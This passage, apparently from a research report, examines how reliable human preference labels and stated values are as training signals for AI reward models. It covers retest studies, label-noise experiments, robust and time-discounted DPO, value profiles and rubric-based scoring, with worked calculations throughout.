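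Researchers can also model the noise in each trial while estimating each person's lasting tendency. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports that traditional statistics suggested poor reliability for a set of tasks, but that retest reliability was good to excellent for nearly all of them under this kind of model. *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, which tested people with alcohol use disorder on their smartphones, reports that modelling both sessions together raised the reliability of a task about stopping a response from 0.51 to 0.70. The higher figures apply to the estimated tendency. Raw scores from a single session still contain the noise, and a developer with one choice per person on each pair has little data for modelling it.

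Some estimates in economics reverse the usual ranking, with a signal-to-noise ratio three to ten times higher for preferences inferred from paid choices than for personality questionnaires. These estimates don't directly contradict the retests, because personality questions aren't about risk, but they are another reason not to treat instability as a property of choices in general.

### Dividing money between oneself and a stranger

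One measure based on choices lasts about as well as a good questionnaire. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with their own. The slider version has six items, each of which asks the person to pick a division of money or points from a range. One range runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for a stranger to 50 for oneself and 100 for the stranger. The score is an angle based on the average amounts over all six items:

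angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50))

Someone who keeps an average of 85 and gives an average of 68 has a score of about 27 degrees. Scores between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees count as prosocial, and those between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees count as individualistic.

de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 Dutch adults through six monthly rounds. Correlations between rounds ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The lowest was between the first and last rounds, five months apart, and it is close to the 0.68 that Frey and colleagues found for self-rated risk attitudes after six months. Among the 230 people included in all six rounds, the intraclass correlation was 0.78. That is just short of 0.8, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest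 reliability* (2025) gives as a usual benchmark for retests after only one or two weeks.

The slider has several advantages over the risk tasks. All six items concern the same trade-off, and people differ widely in how they make it, with scores in the Dutch sample peaking near both 8 and 35 degrees. Many participants could also follow a simple rule, such as taking as much as possible or dividing the points fairly, and apply it again a month later.

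The researchers also removed about 14% of responses as inconsistent across the six items. A stricter filter raised the intraclass correlation to 0.90 but left only 103 people. Some of the stability therefore comes from excluding careless or undecided answers. A developer who did the same would learn less about the people who waver.

Sorting people into types made small shifts look larger. On average, 12% of people changed category from one month to the next, most often those near the boundary. Someone who moves from 22 to 23 degrees becomes "prosocial" with almost no change in behaviour. Many of the kidney patients' changes also came from close calls.

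The Dutch participants divided hypothetical points. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier study of students by Reyna and colleagues in which scores correlated at 0.75 over one week without payment, but only 0.35 with real money. The paid group had only 62 people, but the 95% interval around its correlation runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.55, well below 0.75. Payment may have made people less consistent, or it may have made their choices more alike, which would lower the correlation even if each person was just as consistent. Someone who is generous with hypothetical points also gives up no money, so unpaid choices may partly express how people would like to see themselves, as a value statement can.

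### Stated and inferred weights for products

Market researchers face much the same choice as AI developers. They can ask buyers how much they care about each feature of a product, or infer it from the buyers' choices. The weights that buyers state directly are called self-explicated weights, and Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) cite work on this method going back to Leigh, MacKay and Summers (1984). Inferring weights from judgments of whole products is called conjoint analysis.

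Take a laptop with two attributes. Battery life runs from 8 to 16 hours and the price from $1,000 down to $600. Let b and p be the laptop's position on each range, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. If the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, the laptop's value to a buyer is

V = w × b + (1 − w) × p

In point allocation, a buyer states the weights directly by dividing 100 points between the attributes, perhaps giving 60 to battery life and 40 to price, so that w = 0.6. In direct rating, the buyer scores each attribute separately, perhaps 90 for battery life and 60 for price, and the researcher rescales the scores to add up to 1, which again gives w = 0.6.

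The researcher infers w, the weight a buyer puts on battery life, and 1 − w, the weight on price, from the buyer's choices. Laptop A has 16 hours of battery life and costs $1,000, so its value is w. Laptop B has 8 hours and costs $600, so its value is 1 − w. A buyer who picks A must have a w above 0.5. The researcher then offers a version of A with 12 hours at the same price, which is worth 0.5w. If the buyer now picks B, w must be between 0.5 and 0.67. If the buyer switches to A on this second choice in a retest, the estimate moves above 0.67, although the buyer's priorities may not have changed.

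With more choices, a researcher can allow for wavering by fitting a formula like Bradley-Terry:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(k(V_A − V_B))

Here k measures how consistently the buyer follows the weights. With w = 0.6 and k = 5, the buyer picks A over B 73% of the time and makes the same choice in test and retest only 61% of the time, even though the weights never change. If the researcher recovers those weights accurately from many choices, the formula will recommend A every time.

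#### How repeatable the weights are

In *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, people stated their weights for product attributes twice, and both sets were used to choose among simulated products. The two sets led to the same choice 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% with point allocation. People also preferred direct rating. Point allocation may be harder to repeat because extra points for battery life must come from another attribute, so one error changes at least two weights.

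These percentages are not directly comparable with the 82% for repeated gambles, because people can waver on each pair when they choose again, while a formula applied to stated weights adds no noise of its own. A fairer comparison would use weights inferred from two separate sets of choices. Boerstler and colleagues did this for kidney patients, and models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, between the figures for point allocation and direct rating. But the options were different, and agreement also depends on how many alternatives there are and how close they are in value.

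The reliability of inferred weights also depends on the method. *Conjoint Analysis Reliability* compared three ways of collecting judgments across five product categories and two price levels: whole product descriptions, tables that trade one attribute against another, and paired comparisons. It measured reliability in two ways. Most of these variations had a significant effect, and many interacted, so the most reliable method for one product may not be the most reliable for another. The gap between 88% and 74% shows that stated weights depend on the method too. A developer who compared only one version of each approach could easily mistake a difference in question design for a difference between statements and choices.

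In a choice experiment, people choose among options with several listed attributes. Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, gave people the same questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, with real economic incentives. They compared the choices themselves, the preferences behind them and the amount of random error. The laptop buyer with w = 0.6 and k = 5 would show poor agreement between choices but good agreement between preferences.

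Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked people to repeat five choices about wind power in central Germany after eleven months. Each choice had three alternatives, so random answers would match only a third of the time. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, people in Germany and France repeated 16 choices between health states after four to six weeks. Those choices involved 11 attributes, so they were much more demanding than a choice between two laptops.

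### Whether stable statements predict behaviour

A stable self-description can still be inaccurate. Eisenberg and colleagues tested how well questionnaires and tasks predicted eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, mental health, obesity and income. They fitted their models on some participants and tested them on others. Questionnaires explained an average of 10% of the variation, with a range of 3% to 29%. Tasks explained an average of 1% and never more than 6%.

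Eisenberg and colleagues obtained this result using five broader scores that combined the tasks and were highly reliable on a retest, so unreliability does not explain it. Making a task more reliable therefore does not guarantee that it will measure something relevant to daily life.

The outcomes were self-reports, however, which favours the questionnaires. Someone who exaggerates their drinking may also exaggerate their impulsiveness. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that people may also infer the trait from the behaviour. If someone concludes that they are impulsive because they know they drink heavily, their questionnaire answers just restate the outcome.

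Frey and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Self-rated risk attitudes correlated with reported risky behaviour at 0.13 on average, and task scores correlated with it at 0.03. Correcting for unreliability raises these figures only to about 0.20 and 0.05. Some of their scales ask how likely people are to do specific things, such as go white-water rafting, which is close to asking about the behaviour itself. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) tried to avoid this overlap by asking people how attracted they were to risks in each of six areas of life. It found that general attitudes to risk were a poor predictor of how often people took risks.

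Comparing questionnaires with reports from other people avoids the problem of shared self-report. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity in which questionnaires correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the participants, while tasks correlated with those reports at about 0.1. They also cite evidence that self-reported impulsivity and self-control predict outcomes such as teenage pregnancy and financial security better than tasks do. These findings make it unlikely that questionnaires only measure people's private self-image. For risk attitudes specifically, Bagaïni and colleagues say there is little evidence on prediction and call for tests against objective records such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests.

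Netzer and Srinivasan found that an adaptive method of stating weights, which tailors the questions to earlier answers, predicted people's later test choices better than adaptive conjoint analysis did. Weights inferred from choices ought to have had the advantage, because market research tries to predict choices. The adaptive method also predicted these choices better than the traditional way of stating weights, so the quality of the questions mattered as well as their type. Other marketing researchers had been surprised to find that adding conjoint judgments to directly stated weights did not improve predictions.

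### From risk and products to moral values

If statements about risk are stable because people can recall how they have behaved, statements about values that people act on regularly should be stable too. People asked how much they value honesty or loyalty can draw on years of conversations and friendships, but they have probably never had to weigh a patient's wait for a kidney against the patient's age. The risk findings are therefore a better guide to everyday values than to rare dilemmas, although no study has tested this difference directly.

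Moral behaviour is also harder to use as a check on what people say. In the collection by Bagaïni and colleagues, reports of how often people took ethical risks had a reliability of 0.18, while reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91. Many people smoke daily or not at all, but dishonest acts may be too rare or too embarrassing to report consistently. If a statement about ethics had a reliability of 0.61 and matched people's true conduct perfectly, it would correlate with reports of that conduct at only about 0.33.

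Social value orientation comes closest of these measures to a moral value, since it concerns how much a person will give up for someone else. Its stability suggests that choices can reveal lasting moral differences when every item poses the same trade-off. Pairs of AI responses rarely all pose the same one. One pair may set honesty against kindness and the next detail against brevity, so a person's choices can't be combined into a score on any one value unless someone first works out what each pair tests.

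Product weights carry over less easily. Sixteen hours of battery life means the same thing to every buyer, but Klingefjord and colleagues found that "honesty" meant different things to different people. The formula for a laptop's value also assumes that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. Many people in the kidney interviews could not put numbers on such weights. To apply someone's stated weights to two AI responses, a developer would first need a person or a model to judge how honest and kind each response was. Those judgments might be no more repeatable than a direct choice between the two.

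## What each signal's errors do in training

A developer can get good labels from a person who wavers by asking more than once. Suppose someone picks their favoured reply with probability 0.8 each time, which corresponds to the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If they judge the same pair three times and the developer keeps the majority answer, it will be their favoured reply about 90% of the time (51.2% when all three answers match it, plus 38.4% when exactly two do). Two majorities from separate occasions would agree about 81% of the time. With five judgments, the majority would be their favoured reply 94% of the time.

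### Repeating labels and pooling them

Averaging repeated judgments helps least when people are least consistent. If someone picks their favoured reply only 60% of the time, taking the majority of three judgments raises the figure to only 65%. Averaging doesn't help at all when the choices are random. If the 68% agreement came instead from a mixture of settled views (36% of answers) and random choices (64%), two majorities of three would still agree only 68% of the time.

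A developer can't distinguish the two situations with three labels per pair, because all three will match 52% of the time in both. Four labels are enough to distinguish them, because a person who picks their usual answer with probability 0.8 on every pair would split two against two on 15% of pairs, while the mixture would produce such ties on 24%. These figures assume that the answers are independent. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, the later labels add no information.

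Labeling one pair three times also costs about as much as labeling three pairs once each. Because a reward model averages over similar pairs, labeling more pairs is often the better use of the money, with repeat labels on a small sample to measure the noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless answer. That is well above the 20% that the ten-person retest implies if everyone wavers equally. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser, probably because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

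Pooling single labels from different people averages out errors just as repeating one person's labels does, provided everyone favours the same reply and errs independently. The two methods are no longer equivalent when people favour different replies. Suppose 60% of users favour a detailed reply, 40% favour a short one, and everyone's label matches their preference 80% of the time. The detailed reply will get 56% of the labels. A large enough pool will identify the majority's favourite, but it won't tell the developer which users want the short reply.

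Pooling labels can even favour the reply that fewer users prefer. If 55% of users favour the detailed reply but choose it only 60% of the time, while the other 45% choose the short one 95% of the time, the detailed reply will get about 35% of the labels. The minority may be more consistent because they care more, which some people would say makes this the right result, but their consistency may also come from habit or from applying one crude rule to everything. The same question of whose answers should count arises with the harm verdicts that flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators.

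### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how much random error in its training labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 pairs of responses from a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the resulting data.

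The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and did not reach chance until half the labels were wrong. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it would halve with 16.3% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

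Under the Bradley-Terry formula, swapping some preference labels can shrink the gap between two replies' scores without changing which reply ranks first. If people choose a reply 80% of the time and a developer swaps 30% of the labels, the reply's recorded share becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The model should still rank that reply first, so its accuracy on the pair is unchanged, but the score gap that fits the recorded share falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

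A smaller gap does no harm if every score shrinks in proportion, because the best response still has the highest score and a developer can scale the scores back up before training. Changes in ranking matter more. Compared with training on the original labels, the smaller model's preference was reversed on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were swapped, and on 20% when 30% were swapped. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without any swapping, since two training runs rarely give identical scores.

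The correlation between the scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The random errors had weakened what the model learned about quality, and its existing bias toward longer responses accounted for more of the score.

To see what this does to a chatbot's output, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. It rated them less favourably as the share of swapped labels rose, and with half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. This comparison favours the original labels, because the model trained on them was also the judge. Every reward model scored its own picks higher when it had more responses to choose from. This was inevitable, because the highest of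 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, but a developer watching only those scores would think that selection was working.

The total error is probably higher than Wu's percentages because the dataset already contained noise. Wu estimates this noise at 10% to 15%, since researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of the labels. But if both groups erred equally often and independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. Swapping 30% of the labels would then leave about 40% wrong. The true figure could be lower, since some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

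Wu also swapped every label in either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap in scores or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs did far more damage. Wu takes this as a warning, because people are most easily misled about close pairs. But people who can't decide between two replies pick each about half the time, so their indecision would reverse only about half of the labels on close pairs.

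These models are small by current standards, and Wu did not train a chatbot on their scores. Other evidence suggests that such training is more sensitive to label errors than accuracy figures imply. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut a trained chatbot's performance by 30%, measured by how often its responses win comparisons. Hidden repeats could give a developer an early warning. If an annotator who picks their favoured reply 80% of the time also clicked the wrong button on one label in ten, retest agreement would fall from 68% to about 62%, a much larger change than the 0.9 points in accuracy.

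### Training methods that allow for noise

Several methods try to correct for unreliable labels during training. Many build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each response by how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it than before training.

Robust DPO assumes that every label starts out correct and then flips with the same known probability ε. In the account given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it replaces the usual loss L with

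L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. The denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where labels flip half the time and contain no information. The guide suggests that values of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. Repeated gambles, with 82% agreement, would be in the middle of that range. The ten-person retest would be at the top of it if everyone wavered equally, but at 0.32 if the answers were a mixture of settled views and coin tosses.

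This correction suits misclicks and lapses in attention, but it can badly exaggerate weak preferences when applied to ordinary wavering. Suppose a person has a real but weak preference and picks the gentle reply over the firm one 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry training already represents this as a score gap of 1.39. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, the correction treats every choice of the firm reply as a mistake. This implies that the person would otherwise pick the gentle reply 100% of the time, which requires an infinite score gap.

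Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method assumes that an annotator first forms a true intention, which follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and that something external, such as a distraction, may then flip the label. If p is the chance that the true intention favours a response and ε the flip rate for that pair, then

recorded share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The method estimates ε from the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how far apart their scores are. In tests with simulated flips on the UltraFeedback dataset, a small model's accuracy with ordinary DPO fell from 68.2% with no added flips to 51.9% when 40% of labels were wrong. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 47.7% with robust DPO and from 73.1% to 70.8% with the new method.

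The errors in the simulation were unusually easy to find. Xu and colleagues calculated a flip probability for each pair from features of the responses and flipped the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8. The errors therefore followed a rule that a model could learn, which random errors would not. With real labels, the method also has to estimate how much of the variation is error. If 62% of the recorded labels favour one response, a true preference of 80% with a flip rate of 0.3 fits equally well as a true preference of 62% with no flips. When the estimated flip rate for a pair is above 0.5, the method can train the chatbot towards the response that the annotator rejected, which overrides a genuine preference if the annotator meant the label.

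#### Giving recent choices more weight

If people's preferences have drifted, old labels are out of date, and ordinary training treats the conflict between old and new ones as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each label's contribution to the DPO loss by a discount that grows with its age:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time, t is when the person made the choice, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. The method assumes that changes in preference last, that their total size has a limit, and that training should follow the latest preferences.

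Son and colleagues tested the discounted method on simulated drift. In one dataset, the preferences moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In other datasets, the labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's, and the method's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when most preferences had changed shortly before the end.

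When nothing has changed, discounting with γ = 0.95 makes 100 equal batches of labels average out random noise only about as well as 39 unweighted batches would. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in a test without drift, so the extra noise matters mainly when labels are scarce, as they are for a single user.

Newer methods also rely on simulated people. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences change quickly and then settle, and leaves out continuous change as unrealistic. *PREFER* (2026), a method for personalised summaries of product reviews, shifts a simulated user's interest steadily from one aspect of a product to another, and its estimates lag behind. Neither simulation resembles the behaviour in the kidney and gamble studies, where people often switched to the other option and then switched back. A method designed for drift could treat each switch as a real change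 in preference and update its estimates to match.

| Training method | Instability it assumes | What it would handle badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | Random variation around fixed scores | Lasting changes of mind |
| Robust DPO | Correct labels that flip at one known rate | Weak preferences, which it exaggerates |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed intentions, with flips that depend on the pair | Errors without a pattern, or genuine tastes that look like errors |
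| Son and colleagues | Lasting drift, with recent choices the most relevant | Later answers that come from fatigue or habit |
| *PEARL* | A rapid change that then settles | Continuous change |

Keswani and colleagues argue that training should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue. None of these methods can tell the two apart, because their only inputs are choices and, at most, dates. Giving older labels less weight would favour the simpler rules that many participants in the kidney study ended up with, whether they reached them through reflection or boredom.

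### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that most annotators share. Suppose people like two replies equally but pick whichever they see first 60% of the time. If a company always shows its new chatbot's reply first, the new chatbot will win about 60% of comparisons instead of 50%, and collecting more labels will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

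Pooling judgments by majority vote amplifies this bias. A majority of 25 such annotators would favour the first reply about 85% of the time. Two majorities of 25 would agree 74% of the time, compared with 52% for two single judgments, so a developer who judged the labels by retest agreement would conclude that pooling had made them better.

The remedy depends on where the bias comes from. Showing each reply first half the time cancels the effect of order. Using several versions of the instructions reduces the effect of any one wording, though all the versions may share a bias. A preference for long or confident replies is harder to remove because length and confidence are features of the replies themselves, so changing the order doesn't help. Developers can compare replies of similar length, but then they learn nothing about how much detail people want.

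*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tries to handle some of these errors mathematically. It allows labels to flip more often in one direction than the other, and gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on such labels is equivalent to training on labels with equal flip rates in both directions, and it uses a loss function that tolerates equal flip rates. The method still fails if every annotator always chooses GPT-4's output. The labels would then have 100% retest agreement, but they would identify which model wrote each response without indicating which response was better.

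### From a value statement to a label

Before a value statement can train a chatbot, a person or, more often, a language model has to judge which responses fit it. The model reads the statement and two responses, then picks one or scores both. Training on the moral graphs of Klingefjord and colleagues would also need this step, since a winning card doesn't specify which of two replies follows it. The judge can misapply the statement even when the statement itself is stable.

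#### Predicting people's ratings from value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how well a written description of someone's values predicts their answers. They gave a language model some of a person's ratings and had it write a value profile, a list of values the person might hold, such as "Appreciates simplicity". A second model, trained on other people's data, read the profile and predicted the person's remaining answers. For comparison, the second model also predicted those answers with no information about the person, and with the ratings instead of the profile.

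| What people judged | Options | No information | Value profile | Person's other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion questions | 2 to 6 | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 2 | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Toxicity of conversations | 3 | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| AI responses (PRISM) | 2 | 56.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

The profiles raised accuracy in every case, by 4 to 8 percentage points. PRISM is the most relevant case because its task was to predict which of two AI responses a person preferred, but its gain was small and uncertain. People's stated preferences about AI, which PRISM also includes, raised accuracy only to 58.4%. A variable that apparently records just the order of the items in the question about those preferences did better, at 60.4%, so differences of this size in PRISM mean little.

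A model inferred the profiles from people's ratings, so they are not value statements in the usual sense, and nobody asked the people whether the descriptions were right. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that interviews might be a better source. Their results show how much a short text about values can convey to a model, but not how well a person's own account would work.

One of their datasets, ValuePrism, isolates the application step. Each "rater" is a single value, right or duty, and the label records whether an action is moral, immoral or context-dependent in light of it. No person's change of mind affects the labels, and the model can read the exact value behind each one, yet it predicted only 80.1% of them correctly. Some of the labels may be wrong, but even a perfectly stable statement of a value leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

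Judgments of AI responses seem to be harder to predict from a person's values than most other judgments. Sorensen and colleagues took pairs of profiles that had led to very different predictions and asked another model to match each profile to its prediction. The model was right only 80% of the time on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot replies, compared with 90% to 96% on the other five datasets. Someone who values individual liberty will probably have a fairly predictable view of refusing a vaccine, but it is much harder to tell which of two chatbot replies they will like.

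#### Scoring research reports with written criteria

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, compared written criteria with experts' choices. Sixteen experts judged 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, with three experts on each pair, and the majority decided the label. A language model then scored each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion in a list, called a rubric, and combined the scores v using the rubric's weights w:

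score = Σ(w × v) / Σw

A general rubric that people wrote for all reports picked the experts' favourite 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, barely above the 59.9% GPT-5 reached by comparing the reports without a rubric. The best result, 65.7%, came from a model that Lv and colleagues trained to write rubrics that agree with experts' choices. Good criteria for this task therefore depended on the experts' choices, including any noise in them.

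Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit for any such method. The limit could be much higher. If each expert picked a shared favourite with probability 0.83, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the favourite would match 92% of the majority labels. The limit would be 71.4% only if every pair were either completely clear or a coin toss. The remaining errors may therefore come more from the rubrics or the scoring model than from the experts.

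Better rubrics also made better training signals. Lv and colleagues trained a research system on each kind of rubric, and its overall benchmark score was 42.9 with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's and 49.3 with the trained ones. Language models graded the benchmark, so these scores don't show directly that people would prefer the higher-scoring reports.

#### A steady statement and an unsteady reader

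Take the parent who wants a chatbot to attend to whether their children feel safe enough to explain themselves. Suppose an interview captures this value 95% of the time and something that favours the opposite reply the other 5%. Two interviews would then agree 90.5% of the time. A language model reads the statement and picks the reply that fits it, and it is right 70% of the time. The label will match the parent's usual choice if both steps go right or both go wrong:

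0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

If the parent had picked a reply directly, the label would have been right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. The statement is far more repeatable than the choice (90.5% against 68%), but the labels derived from it are worse. The model would have to apply the statement correctly about 83% of the time for those labels to be as accurate as the direct choice.

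Testing the final labels for repeatability might not reveal the problem. If the model made new random errors each time, two sets of labels would agree only 56% of the time, and a developer would notice. But if it always read a given statement and pair the same way, the labels would agree 90.5% of the time even though only 68% of them were right. For example, it might always pick the reply with the softest tone, even when that reply gently tells the children to stop making excuses.

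More labels can make up for some of this. The parent may have the patience to judge only 50 pairs, while a model can apply one statement to 50,000. If the model's reading errors are independent, a majority of five of its labels on the same pair is right about 80% of the time, the same as one direct choice, even though all five share any error in the statement. Labels on different pairs that pose the same trade-off could average out similarly. But if the model consistently mistakes a soft tone for safety, all 50,000 labels will share that mistake, and the 50 noisy choices may be the better guide.

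A developer can use a few direct choices to find out how well the statement is working. In the example, the labels would match the parent's choices 61% of the time, which looks worse than it is, because even perfect labels would match only 80% of such choices. If the two kinds of error are independent, the developer can correct for this:

true accuracy = (observed match − 0.2) / 0.6 = (0.608 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.68

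The figures 0.2 and 0.6 come from the parent's retest agreement, so the check requires asking the parent to repeat some choices. If raters in PRISM were as inconsistent as this parent, the same correction would raise the accuracy of value profiles from 60% to 67%, and of predictions with no information from 57% to 61%. The correction would overstate the accuracy of any model that shared the raters' biases, such as favoring longer replies, because the model would match some of their errors as well as their preferences.
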